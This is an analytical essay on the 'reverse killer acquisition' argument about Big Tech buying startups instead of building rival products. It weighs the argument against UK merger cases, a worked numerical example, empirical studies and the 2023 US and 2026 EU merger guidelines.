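# "Reverse killer acquisitions": the argument of Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti about Big Tech's purchases of startups

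## What the 2020 column said and what a "reverse killer acquisition" is

In a reverse killer acquisition, a company buys another and then drops, or never starts, its own competing effort in the target's market. Suppose a large online platform is building a card-payment service for small shops, then buys a startup that already sells one and shelves its own project. The startup's service continues under its new owner, so shops can still buy everything that was on sale before. But they lose the competing service that the platform might have launched in a couple of years.

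*How Tech Rolls*, by the economists Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti (2020), gave this pattern its name. The column appeared on 11 May 2020 on VoxEU, the policy site of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, and a slightly fuller version followed the same month in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, a periodical on competition law and economics. The three economists wanted authorities to examine such deals much more closely, and they wanted very dominant buyers to have to show why consumers would gain.

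Cristina Caffarra worked in London for Charles River Associates (CRA), a consultancy that gives economic advice in merger cases. Gregory Crawford was at the University of Zurich and Tommaso Valletti at Imperial College London. They disclose in an endnote that CRA had advised on all three of the UK cases the column relies on, and that Crawford and Valletti had no part in those cases. Caffarra worked for the buyers in two of them, which the column treats as examples of the problem. CRA's *PayPal/iZettle*, a short case note, lists her on the team that advised PayPal and iZettle, and CRA's *Amazon/Deliveroo* lists her on the team that advised Amazon. The column argues against the interests of clients like these, which is some reassurance. But readers can't check its claim that buyers' internal documents often show an in-house project already under way, because it cites no documents.

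### Merger control and the deals nobody reviewed

Under merger control, public authorities review company purchases and may block them or attach conditions. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decides whether a deal would substantially lessen competition. It works in two phases. According to the CMA, officials in Phase 1 look only for a "realistic prospect" of harm, while the Phase 2 panel must decide whether harm is more likely than not.

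Either way, the authority needs a theory of harm, an account of how this particular deal would damage competition. It also needs a counterfactual, which is what would probably have happened without the deal. When two shops on the same street merge, the counterfactual is mostly that they would have carried on as they are now. It is harder to work out when one firm does not yet sell what the other sells, but could. Economists call the pressure from such a firm potential competition. The CMA asks whether the firm would probably have entered the market without the merger, and whether its entry would have made competition stronger.

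Authorities had tended not to get that far with tech deals. According to Caffarra and colleagues, officials saw a platform adding a complementary product, thought this efficient, and dismissed potential entry as too speculative to worry about. Caffarra and colleagues counted nearly 500 purchases by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft since 2010, of which authorities had reviewed very few. This rough count comes from Wikipedia's lists (about 180 deals for Google, 94 for Microsoft, 84 for Apple, 75 for Facebook and just over 60 for Amazon) and leaves out minority stakes and every other large platform.

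The fear about those unreviewed deals was mostly of killer acquisitions, in which the buyer ends the target's competing product or project. It drew on a study of the pharmaceutical industry by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, who looked for deals after which an established drug company discontinued a competing project. On VoxEU, Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti give the study's conservative estimate as about 6% of deals. Latham, Tecu and Bagaria, three CRA consultants who wrote in the same issue of the Chronicle, put it at 5 to 7%. Even at that rate the harm can be large, because consumers lose a great deal whenever a discontinued project would have broken a monopoly. Pharmaceuticals suit this kind of counting because markets are fairly easy to define and researchers can follow what became of a drug project. There was no similarly direct evidence for tech.

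### Whose project ends

Caffarra and colleagues write mostly about purchases in which the giant threatened the startup, even though the startup posed no danger to the giant's main business. They accept that giants also buy startups that threaten them, and mention Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp as the usual examples, but describe this category as important but narrow.

| | Killer acquisition | Reverse killer acquisition |
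|---|---|---|
| Whose project ends? | The target's | The buyer's |
| Where do customers lose a competitor? | Typically in the buyer's core market | In the target's market, which the buyer would have entered or fought harder in |
| Who was the threat to whom? | The startup to the buyer | The buyer to the startup |

The mechanism is a choice that companies themselves call "buy versus build". A platform wants a capability it lacks. It has the money and engineers to develop one, and may have already started. Then a startup comes up for sale, and the platform buys it and no longer needs its own project. The market ends up with one fewer competitor than it would have had, even if the buyer sincerely wants the startup's product to succeed. In that case, an investigator who searches the buyer's emails for a plan to bury a rival will find nothing.

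Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti describe two outcomes. The buyer either quietly shelves its own project, or takes the target apart and uses the pieces in that project. They say that the buyer's effort dies "either way", but in the second outcome the buyer's project plainly survives and the target's independent one is gone, which looks more like an ordinary killer acquisition. In both outcomes, two separate efforts become one. The term is clearest if it covers only the first outcome and the case where the buyer never starts a project of its own.

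The distinction between killer and reverse killer acquisitions is also less clear outside tech. Latham and colleagues note that in pharmaceuticals, a killer acquisition is any deal that leads either side to cancel a project anticompetitively, so the word "reverse" adds little. They point to Johnson & Johnson's attempt to buy TachoSil, a patch that stops bleeding. The European Commission worried that the deal would keep Johnson & Johnson from bringing its own patch to Europe.

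Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti believe that reverse killer acquisitions are much more common in tech than killer acquisitions, but they give no count. The closest thing to a count comes from Latham and colleagues, who sorted 409 purchases that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple made between 2009 and March 2020. Only 33 of the targets (8%) overlapped with the buyer's core business or were close enough to it to grow into a rival. Latham and colleagues also looked at prices, since a serious threat should be expensive to buy. Of the 117 deals with a public price, 16 (14%) involved such a target and cost more than $50 million. Most of the other purchases looked like attempts to acquire new capabilities or move into new fields.

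This is decent evidence that killer acquisitions are rare in tech, but it does not show that reverse ones are common, because Latham and colleagues did not check whether the buyers in the remaining deals would otherwise have built the products themselves. They also worked at Caffarra's firm and thank her for sharing ideas, so their study is hardly independent.

### Three UK cases

Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti claim only that three CMA cases had "some of this flavour". Of the three buyers, only Amazon is among the five platforms whose purchases they counted.

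PayPal agreed in May 2018 to pay $2.2 billion for iZettle, a Swedish firm whose small card readers connect to a shopkeeper's phone. PayPal already sold such a reader in the UK, PayPal Here, but it was losing ground. PayPal told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that without the deal it would have carried on much as before. The CMA's inquiry group read PayPal's internal papers and did not believe this. The group concluded in *Completed acquisition by PayPal Holdings, Inc. of iZettle AB* (2019) that PayPal would have substantially improved or replaced PayPal Here, though not quickly. The concern was therefore that the deal would prevent PayPal from becoming a stronger rival to iZettle.

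The CMA still cleared the deal, in June 2019, because enough other competitors remained. Two newer card-reader firms, Square and SumUp, were growing fast. In a survey of PayPal's and iZettle's customers, over 30% said they would switch to a traditional card terminal if prices rose, and the CMA estimated that the two largest suppliers to smaller merchants, Worldpay and Barclaycard, had a combined share of almost 60%. The CMA also checked whether the deal was an ordinary killer acquisition, because PayPal had paid about twice the minimum value of $1.1 billion that iZettle had expected, nine days earlier, from a stock market flotation. It found no sign that PayPal had paid the premium to reduce competition.

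Sabre's bid for Farelogix fits the definition best, at least in part. Sabre runs one of the three big systems through which travel agents book flights. Farelogix sold "merchandising" software, which lets airlines offer extras such as legroom or meals. Its product worked with any airline's reservation system, while Sabre's worked only with Sabre's own. Sabre was developing a product without that limit, and the CMA concluded in *Anticipated acquisition by Sabre Corporation of Farelogix Inc* (2020) that Sabre would probably have one within three to five years. Airlines would then have had three significant suppliers (Sabre, Farelogix and Amadeus), rather than the two they would have had with the merger. The CMA thought Sabre was unlikely to develop the technology itself if it owned Farelogix.

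That is a reverse killer acquisition almost exactly as the column describes it. But the group also objected that Farelogix threatened Sabre's main business, because it helped airlines reach travel agents without going through systems like Sabre's.

The CMA blocked the deal on 9 April 2020. Two days earlier a federal court in Delaware had refused to do so. According to the US Department of Justice, which had brought that suit, the judge accepted as fact that the two firms competed, but held that a Supreme Court precedent prevented him from treating them as rivals in the same market. The American case concerned only the threat Farelogix posed to Sabre. The department never pursued the merchandising point, as Latham and colleagues observe, so the court did not address the reverse theory. PYMNTS's *UK court dismisses Sabre’s challenge of CMA decision* reports that Sabre gave up the purchase and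 Accelya bought Farelogix instead. The Competition Appeal Tribunal dismissed Sabre's challenge to the CMA's decision on 21 May 2021, according to the CMA's *Sabre / Farelogix merger inquiry* page.

Amazon bought a 16% stake in Deliveroo, a British food-delivery company. Amazon had run its own restaurant-delivery service in the UK from 2016 until closing it in 2018. The CMA feared that the stake would discourage Amazon from returning to the market.

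Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti misstated the status of the Amazon/Deliveroo case. Their VoxEU endnote lists it as "unconditionally approved" after Phase 2, but in May 2020 the inquiry was still open. According to its *Amazon / Deliveroo merger inquiry* page, the CMA provisionally cleared the deal on 17 April, issued revised provisional findings on 24 June and gave final clearance on 4 August. The April clearance was based on Deliveroo's claim that the pandemic would bankrupt it without Amazon's money, and had nothing to do with potential competition. The CMA accepted that claim until Deliveroo's finances recovered.

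The final reasoning is much more useful for testing the idea. In the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Amazon of a minority shareholding and certain rights* (2020), the inquiry group found that Amazon would probably have re-entered UK restaurant delivery within five years, which Amazon denied. The group added that it would not expect Amazon to enter independently if it bought Deliveroo outright, which is the effect the reverse killer theory describes.

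The CMA cleared the deal because Amazon's stake was only 16%. If Amazon took an order on which Deliveroo would have made £1 of profit, it would lose the full £1 if it owned all of Deliveroo, but only 16p with a 16% stake. The CMA's inquiry group judged this loss too small to deter Amazon from re-entering the market if doing so was otherwise profitable. The CMA warned that it could open a new investigation if Amazon acquired a controlling interest.

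The PayPal and Amazon inquiries stretch the idea because neither group required proof that the buyer would have built anything. PayPal might have replaced its card reader by buying or partnering with a different company, and the Amazon group also counted an acquisition or a partnership as a possible way back into restaurant delivery. This doesn't change the number of competitors, since PayPal would still have competed with iZettle if it had used another firm's card reader. It might affect innovation, though, because a buyer that acquires or partners with another company doesn't necessarily develop anything new.

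## Does buying instead of building reduce innovation?

The argument that Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti make about a reverse killer acquisition has four premises:

- The buyer could have entered the startup's market alone, and would have done so.
- The purchase ends that effort.
- Two rival efforts serve consumers better than one.
- The benefits of combining the two firms do not make up for the loss.

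If any of these is false, the deal does no harm of this kind. On VoxEU, Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti write that forgoing innovative effort is "never good for consumers and society as a whole". They repeat this in the full text in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, but in their summary for the Chronicle they write "rarely good for society". The weaker claim is easier to defend, because one counterexample would refute "never". For instance, a platform might drop a project that was going to fail anyway and move its engineers to something useful.

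### Why two efforts might be better than one

Caffarra and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting the objection that buying a startup just saves two firms from doing the same work twice.

Their main reason is that firms try harder when a rival might overtake them. They credit the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product partly replaces the monopolist's existing sales. This also helps explain why a buyer would shelve its own project. Suppose a platform's card reader would earn £10 million a year, £7 million of it from shops that would otherwise use the startup's reader. All £10 million is new money for the platform before it buys the startup, but only £3 million is afterwards, because the platform already owns the startup's sales.

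Caffarra and colleagues also cite a 2020 literature review by Ioannis Kokkoris and Valletti, which concludes that consumers are generally better off when innovative firms do not merge, with exceptions such as when the merged firm can organise its research more efficiently. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation* (De Barsy and Gautier, 2024) describes a more mixed literature. In some models a merger encourages innovation because the merged firm keeps benefits that would otherwise go to imitators. In others the merged firm does less research but its competitors do more. Economic theory therefore gives good reason to worry about lost rivalry, but it can't show which deals reduce innovation.

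The second reason is "kill zones", fields so close to a dominant platform's business that investors avoid funding startups there. *Kill Zone*, a paper by Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, explains how the prospect of a buyout could create one. Switching to a new service takes effort, and many digital services become more useful as more people join. If customers expect the platform to buy the newcomer, fewer switch early. The startup is then worth less, and investors are less willing to fund it. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales found some support for this in venture capital investment after major purchases by Facebook and Google. Caffarra and colleagues infer that platforms already deter some challengers, so merger policy should protect the innovation that remains.

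Kill zones are a weak reason to worry about reverse killer acquisitions in particular. Caffarra and colleagues tie the kill zone mainly to platforms' core businesses, but in a reverse killer acquisition the buyer enters a market outside its core.

Their third reason is that consumers may gain a lot if both efforts turn into real competitors. They say the gain is potentially huge when the startup could have ended a near-monopoly, but that describes an ordinary killer acquisition. In the reverse case, the gain depends on who else is in the market. Latham and colleagues point out that losing one entrant matters less if there are 20 similar startups. Caffarra and colleagues use the example of video streaming, where Netflix and "home-grown" services from Amazon and Apple put pressure on the big media companies. Consumers probably did gain, but Amazon's entry was not purely home-grown, as Latham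 and colleagues list the streaming company LoveFilm among its purchases.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A startup's product has an 80% chance of success, and the buyer's own project has a chance *p*, independent of the startup's. Consumers gain 100 if both products exist, 40 if only one does and 0 if neither. If the buyer acquires the startup, it drops its own project, but its money and engineers raise the startup's chance of success to 95%.

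With the deal, the expected gain is 0.95 × 40 = 38. Without it, both products succeed with probability 0.8*p*, and exactly one succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*. The expected gain is therefore:

100 × 0.8*p* + 40 × [0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*] = 32 + 56*p*

| Chance that the buyer's project succeeds (*p*) | Expected gain without the deal | Expected gain with the deal | Effect of the deal on consumers |
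|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 38 | +6 |
| 0.11 | about 38 | 38 | about 0 |
| 0.25 | 46 | 38 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 38 | −22 |

The deal helps consumers only if *p* is below about 0.11, so even a project that will probably fail can be worth keeping. But this result depends heavily on assuming that a second product adds 60 when the first adds 40. If two products together were worth 60, the expected gain without the deal would be 32 + 24*p*, and the deal would help if *p* was below 0.25. This lower combined value is probably more realistic for a market that already has several competitors.

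The example also leaves out development costs. If the deal saves the cost of the buyer's project, society as a whole comes out ahead when that saving is more than the 22 that consumers lose at *p* = 0.5. An authority that counts costs should count profits too. This makes the deal look better still, because part of what consumers gain from competition is lower prices, which reduce the firms' profits. The complaint about duplication therefore has some force if the goal is to maximise society's total gains, but much less if it is to protect consumers.

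### Would the buyer have built anything?

In the example, *p* has to account for both the chance that the buyer would have continued its project and the chance that the project would have worked. If each is 50%, *p* is 0.25. Critics can reasonably say that an authority is guessing at both.

Caffarra and colleagues accept that authorities can't be confident that both efforts would have succeeded, but reply that every merger review involves predicting what would happen without the deal, and that buyers will always deny that they would have entered. They suggest looking at internal documents and any financial comparison the buyer made between buying and building. This is a good answer when the documents show a funded project with staff, but a weaker one when they show a company "thinking about making" a move, which Caffarra and colleagues also count as evidence.

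The UK inquiries show that an authority can sometimes make this judgement. But the CMA chose those cases for detailed investigation, so they provide little evidence about the hundreds of deals that nobody reviewed.

It is easier to check whether a buyer could have built a product than whether it intended to. In *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025) studied 1,190 startup purchases by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm. When one of these firms first bought a startup with patents in a particular technical field, it already had its own patents in that field about nine times out of ten. This suggests that buyers often had relevant expertise, but most of the startups had no patents, and a firm can own a patent in a field without being close to having a competing product. Latham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Amazon,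 which was very good at delivery rounds with many stops. It was unclear how much that would help it deliver hot meals from a restaurant to one customer.

### Do the benefits of integration make up for the loss?

A platform can often get a startup's product to far more people, and much sooner, than the startup could alone. Caffarra and colleagues accept this, but they want authorities to count only benefits that the firms could not get without a merger, such as by agreeing a licence, which is the right test in principle. In the worked example with *p* = 0.5, the combined firm's product would have to be worth just over 63 to consumers, rather than 40, to make up for the lost competition.

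Some deals may well benefit consumers overall, and Latham and colleagues suggest Apple's purchase of Siri and Amazon's purchase of LoveFilm as examples. Both buyers probably had the ability and the motive to enter alone, but other voice assistants and streaming services existed, so a better product that arrived sooner could have outweighed the loss of a competitor. In general, a rival product that is five years away is worth less to consumers than an improvement they can use now.

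Integration can also go badly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Slack Acquisitions* describes startups' ideas languishing inside large companies that have other priorities. Ederer and colleagues found that, on average, more than half of the acquired startups' employees had left within three years. Other companies may benefit from what these employees know, but their departure makes it harder to assume that the buyer will develop the startup's product well.

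### Would the startup exist without the prospect of a sale?

Many founders and investors hope to sell to a large company. If authorities block such sales, some startups may never get funding, and consumers could lose the startup's product as well as the buyer's.

The worked example suggests how large this effect would have to be to outweigh the benefit of blocking deals. Suppose authorities block every deal of this kind. With *p* = 0.5, consumers can expect 60 if the startup exists and 20 if only the buyer's project does, compared with 38 if authorities allow the deals. Blocking them still helps consumers unless more than 55% of the startups disappear. But with *p* = 0.2, losing about 15% of the startups is enough to cancel the benefit.

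Caffarra and colleagues agree that the prospect of a sale often motivates founders, but they note that a startup can also sell to a different buyer or list on the stock market. Two of the UK cases support this point. iZettle was about to list when PayPal bought it, and Farelogix found another buyer after Sabre abandoned its bid. But other buyers may pay less, which would still discourage some investment.

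The evidence on funding is mixed. ITIF's *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023) reports a study of ten years of data, in which the number of venture capital deals in a startup's industry segment rose by 4.7%, 7.0% and 6.1% in the three quarters after a Big Tech purchase. De Barsy and Gautier describe similar research by Prado and Bauer, who found that the increase faded after several quarters. They also cite Gugler and colleagues, who found a significant fall in venture funding. Even a lasting increase would not prove much about innovation, because funding is only a proxy for it. Bauer and Prado, in *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups*, say they used it because most startups have no patents to count.

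The effect may also change over time. *Acquisitions, Innovation and the Entrenchment of Monopoly* (2026), a theoretical article in the RAND Journal of Economics, presents a model in which buyouts always encourage invention in the short run but can reduce it in the longer run if each purchase makes the dominant firm harder to challenge. De Barsy and Gautier also cite work on the software industry by Luise Eisfeld, who found that a stricter merger policy would reduce entry overall, but that blocking only large incumbents' strategic purchases might increase it. The funding objection is therefore a strong argument against blocking startup sales in general, but less so against blocking a few sales to dominant platforms.

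### What happened after the deals

The screening exercise by Latham and colleagues did not count the projects that buyers gave up. In *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, Bottan and Gautier (2025) tracked what happened to the products after 327 purchases by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft between 2015 and 2021. Only 19% of the products were still available under their own name and website, and another 12% survived as part of the buyer's products. The buyer had announced the end of 13%, and 48% had disappeared without an announcement. Bottan and Gautier could not establish what happened to the rest.

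They then looked for possible killer acquisitions among the announced closures. For almost half of the 36 products with enough information, the buyer had an in-house alternative. Apple, for instance, bought Fleetsmith, a service for managing a company's Apple devices. It closed Fleetsmith two years later and pointed customers to alternatives, including its own similar service.

Fleetsmith is the opposite of a reverse killer acquisition, because the buyer's product survived and the startup's did not. A true reverse killer acquisition would usually look harmless in these figures, because the startup's product would still be on sale. The same problem affects Toulouse School of Economics' *Killer acquisitions in digital markets may be more hype than reality* (2023), which covers 12 technology deals that the European Commission reviewed. One reassuring sign it reports is that Garmin still named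 Fitbit as a competitor after Google bought Fitbit. But Fitbit's survival can't show whether Google would have built a rival device without the purchase.

Bottan and Gautier mention the reverse killer theory in *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies* (2025). They found that the five companies tended to buy in fashionable fields. This would fit a strategy of buying startups to avoid innovating themselves but, as they point out, it would equally fit a search for useful technology or skilled staff. They also found that the five companies' purchases of small, young startups fell from 62 in 2015–2017 to only 5 between 2022 and July 2025.

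To study innovation more broadly, Ederer and colleagues compared patenting in technical fields where the eight companies had bought startups with patenting in similar fields where they had not. Patenting in the fields with purchases was already growing before the first one. It continued to grow faster than in the comparison fields only if the companies made more purchases there, and a single purchase made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the companies were buying into fields that were already doing well, which makes it hard to tell what the purchases caused.

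They also found that other inventors cited the startups' patents more often after the deals, which is evidence that buyers don't generally suppress the technology they buy. Ederer also co-wrote the original study of killer acquisitions in pharmaceuticals, so he is unlikely to dismiss the problem. But patent totals for a whole field can rise even if the buyer has cancelled a competing project.

Doan and Mariuzzo come closer to measuring the buyer's own effort. They found that mergers in cloud computing increased the number of patents granted, with a larger effect for market leaders. That counts against the idea that companies generally stop inventing once they start buying. But it doesn't rule out reverse killer acquisitions, since a company can patent more overall while dropping the one project that would have competed with the startup.

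De Barsy and Gautier measured how often the five platforms' new patents cited the patents they had acquired, as a sign of whether they were still developing the technology. They followed 541 patents from nine months before each purchase to three years after it. Citations by the buyer rose at first, but after a year and a half the purchase no longer had a significant effect. Other companies kept building on the same patents for longer, so the decline was not simply due to the technology becoming outdated. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring buyer effort, but it covers only work on the technology the platform bought, not the in-house work it gave up. De Barsy and Gautier mention in a footnote that a platform might give up such work, citing the 2020 column, but they do not test this.

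In *How Do Top Acquirers Compare in Technology Mergers?* (2023), Jin, Leccese and Wagman found no sign that a purchase by one of the five platforms slowed the arrival of new acquirers in the same business category. This offers some reassurance about competition from other firms, but they counted firms that entered by buying a company, so their results can't show whether fewer firms were building their own products.

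None of these studies measures the projects that buyers abandoned. Simon Bishop and Stephen Lewis, who replied to the column for the consultancy RBB Economics, called its arguments "weak and unsubstantiated" in *How Merger Control Rolls* (2021). "Unsubstantiated" is a fair description of the claim that reverse killer acquisitions are much more common than ordinary killer acquisitions. A proper test would need the buyers' internal records to see which teams were working on a competing product before each deal and what they were doing a few years later.

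## Who should have to prove the case, and how merger rules have changed

The buyer holds the records that could show whether a purchase ended a competing project, and it has an incentive to deny that it would have entered the market on its own. When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses, and in merger control that is usually the competition authority.

### Meta/Within and Adobe/Figma

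In October 2021 Meta agreed to buy Within, the maker of Supernatural, a subscription fitness app for virtual-reality headsets. Meta sold headsets and owned Beat Saber, a rhythm game that some people played for exercise, but it had no dedicated fitness app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that review mergers, sued in July 2022 to stop the deal. It argued that Meta would have entered the market itself if it could not buy Within.

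Judge Edward Davila refused to block the purchase on 31 January 2023. He accepted that US law protects potential competition, but the FTC had to show a "reasonable probability" that Meta would have entered the market some other way. He took that to mean a likelihood noticeably above 50%. Meta clearly had the money and the engineers, but in his view it lacked experience in making workout content and the studios to film it. Meta's staff had suggested a fitness version of Beat Saber, perhaps with the exercise company Peloton, but he found that this did not show Meta would probably have entered. Meta completed the purchase in February 2023 and the FTC dropped its case.

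The FTC had evidence that Meta's staff were thinking about a move, which Caffarra and colleagues would count, and it was not enough.

The court's standard also lets through some deals that harm consumers on average. In the worked example above, the deal costs consumers 8 even if the buyer has only a 50% chance of continuing its project and a 50% chance of making it work. But an authority would lose the case if it had to show that entry was noticeably more likely than not.

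Adobe's $20 billion bid for Figma, announced in September 2022, involved much less guesswork. Figma makes the leading software for designing apps and websites, and Adobe already sold a rival, Adobe XD. In November 2023 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Adobe was one of Figma's largest competitors, and the UK's CMA provisionally reached a similar conclusion. The CMA also considered Project Spice, a newer design tool that Adobe had been developing and then cancelled. Adobe argued that XD had failed commercially. Both authorities also feared that the deal would remove Figma as a future challenger to Adobe's Photoshop and Illustrator, which is the ordinary killer-acquisition theory.

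Adobe and Figma abandoned the deal in December 2023, so neither authority had to defend a final decision. The case still shows why timing makes proof difficult. A company that stops investing in a product shortly before buying a rival may have done so because the product was failing or because it expected to buy something better.

### A presumption against dominant buyers

On VoxEU, Caffarra and colleagues say that an authority with unlimited resources could estimate how much consumers would gain on average with and without each deal, much as the worked example does. Real agencies lack the resources for long legal battles over such estimates, so the economists favour a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats a class of deals as harmful unless the merging firms prove otherwise. A "super-dominant" buyer would have to show what it was doing and why consumers would benefit. The economists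 do not say how dominant a firm must be or how much proof would be enough.

Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti draw on earlier proposals to reverse the burden of proof. They quote a background note from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which called the reversal "perhaps the most important proposal" in the debate. They also credit a 2018 lecture by Valletti, work by economists Martin Peitz and Massimo Motta, and a submission to Congress by twelve US academics and practitioners.

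Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti's argument depends on which mistakes do more damage. Blocking a harmless deal is a Type 1 error, or false positive, and allowing a harmful one is a Type 2 error, or false negative. For years, they argue, authorities worried more about Type 1 errors because they expected too much enforcement to stifle innovation and new rivals to correct any Type 2 errors quickly. They think Big Tech's record has refuted this view, and that it is time "to have some false positives after twenty years of false negatives".

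That record is weaker evidence than Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti suggest. They include the hundreds of deals that nobody investigated, but allowing a deal is a Type 2 error only if the deal did harm, and nobody knows how many of those deals did.

Whether blocking these deals helps consumers depends on how many of them are harmful. Suppose an authority reviews 100 deals, can't tell harmful ones from harmless ones, and uses the invented numbers from the worked example. In a harmless deal, the buyer would never have built anything, and consumers gain 6. In a harmful deal, the buyer's own project had a 50% chance of success, and consumers lose 22. Blocking all 100 helps consumers only if at least 22 are harmful. If just 10 are, the authority prevents a loss of 220 but gives up a gain of 540. A presumption of harm would do better than blocking every deal if firms could prove their deals were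 harmless, but it is hard for a firm to prove that it would not have built something.

Caffarra and colleagues also suggest a remedy short of blocking the deal. The merging firms could "clone" the target's technology and let another company develop an unbranded version. That company would replace the competitor that the buyer might have become. The remedy would work less well if the startup's value lay in its staff or existing customers.

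### Choosing the firms in advance

Valletti developed the proposal further in 2024 with the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri. They would make mergers above set thresholds illegal unless the firms proved that the merger itself would create efficiencies and that consumers would share in them. They argue that firms know most about their own plans and costs, so they should have a reason to disclose them.

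Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti use US figures to show how few deals authorities can examine. Of roughly 345,000 mergers and acquisitions over two decades, the federal agencies received notice of 31,500 and looked closely at 970. Agencies blocked or firms abandoned about 300, fewer than one in a thousand of the total. Most of the other deals may well have been harmless, so these figures are better evidence of limited review than of mistakes.

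Much of their economic case concerns firms that already compete. Authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. When firms with shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ merge, the index rises by 2*s*₁*s*₂. If a firm with 20% of a market buys one with 30%, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 30 = 1,200. But if the buyer has no sales in the startup's market, the increase is zero, even if the buyer was likely to enter that market.

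A presumption triggered only by market shares would miss the typical reverse killer acquisition. Lancieri and Valletti would instead select in advance which companies and markets the presumption covers, so a selected platform could face it in a market where it had not yet sold anything.

Their analysis also helps answer the complaint about duplicated work. In their model, a merger never lowers prices if it saves only fixed costs, which do not depend on how much a firm sells. The cost of developing a product is largely fixed, so on this reasoning a platform could not overcome the presumption just by showing that it had saved the expense of building its own product.

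### Is a presumption too close to a ban?

In a 2022 model that the economist Luís Cabral calibrated to real data, a policy that weighs the harms of acquisitions raises welfare by 15%, while a total ban lowers it by 65%. The exact figures depend on the model, but the gap is large enough to be a serious argument against banning Big Tech from buying startups. Caffarra and colleagues propose a presumption rather than a ban, so Cabral's result counts against their proposal only if buyers could rarely overcome that presumption.

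The European record suggests that firms might struggle to prove efficiencies. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memo *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), the European Commission has long been able to clear a merger because its efficiencies outweigh the harm, but has never done so. If the Commission stayed that strict, a presumption that firms could overcome only by proving efficiencies would nearly ban mergers by the companies it covered.

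Bishop and Lewis would keep detailed case-by-case assessment and are "extremely wary" of any presumption. Latham and colleagues accept that an acquisition can harm competition by replacing the buyer's own entry into a market, but they would not change the standard of proof. The legal scholars Manne and Hurwitz argued in 2025 that the law should not favor building over buying.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) is a research centre generally sceptical of expanding merger control. In its comments on draft EU guidelines, it argues more broadly that most mergers are harmless or beneficial, and that the harm from wrongly blocking one is hard to detect afterwards. It adds that when nobody can confidently predict what would have happened without a deal, an authority should conclude that harm is uncertain rather than presume it.

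This rule is reasonable when both sides have the same information, but less so when the uncertainty exists because one side controls the documents and decides what to write down. Authorities can demand internal files, as the UK inquiries showed, but they can't obtain a plan that a careful company never recorded.

A narrower rule might deal with much of the problem. The buyer would have to show that consumers would gain from the purchase only if an authority first found that it had a funded project or a serious internal plan to build its own version. This would leave most acquisitions alone, but it would miss buyers that never start a project and discourage companies that hope to make a purchase from starting one.

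### The US guidelines of 2023

In July 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice published draft merger guidelines that included a general preference for internal growth over acquisition. In the final version that December, they softened this to say that expanding into a concentrated market through internal growth generally benefits competition.

Under the final guidelines, the agencies still have to show a reasonable probability that the buyer would have entered the market another way. They can rely on objective evidence such as the buyer's size, its resources and its past expansion into similar markets, which makes it easier to bring a case when there is no written plan. But guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge in the Meta case had already found a rich and capable company unlikely to enter.

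### The EU guidelines of 2026

The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, replacing those from 2004 and 2008. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that they apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027. It also reports that over the previous ten years the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed, 95% of them without conditions.

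According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), the guidelines include the Commission's first guidance on potential killer acquisitions. They also create an "innovation shield" for mergers that the Commission considers unproblematic and that involve research projects and innovative startups. The Commission's announcement did not mention a buyer's abandoned project, the burden of proof, or any special treatment of the largest platforms. The draft published on 30 April 2026 was much more specific about all three, but the details may have changed in the final text.

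The draft did not change who bears the burden of proof. ICLE's comments describe a system in which the Commission must show that harm is more likely than not, whatever the theory of harm. The merging firms must then substantiate any "theory of benefit", an account of how the deal would help competition. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* confirms that the legal test stayed the same. This falls well short of what Caffarra and colleagues asked for, but it is unsurprising because guidelines explain how the Commission applies EU merger law, and reversing the burden would probably require changing the law itself.

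The draft came closer to the column on abandoned projects. Baeten, Batchelor and colleagues (2026), in *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties*, describe a theory of harm about lost "investment and expansion competition". It covers mergers that lead to the "elimination, discontinuation, downsizing, delay or redirection" of such rivalry between the two firms. That would fit a buyer that shelves its own project, but ICLE explains that the theory concerns investment in existing tangible assets, so a platform's unfinished software would fit better under the draft's separate sections on innovation and potential competition. An OECD paper shows that the older EU guidelines already addressed potential competition by covering mergers with a possible entrant.

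### Who could use the innovation shield?

The draft set stricter rules for "gatekeepers", the large digital platforms that the EU has designated under its Digital Markets Act, but lawyers disagreed about how much stricter. Baeten and colleagues say that the draft excluded gatekeepers from the shield altogether. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”*, which quotes the draft, says that gatekeepers lost only a special exception for startup purchases and could still use the shield if they met its ordinary conditions. The quoted wording supports this narrower reading, and Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines* also lists the gatekeeper restriction only for startup purchases.

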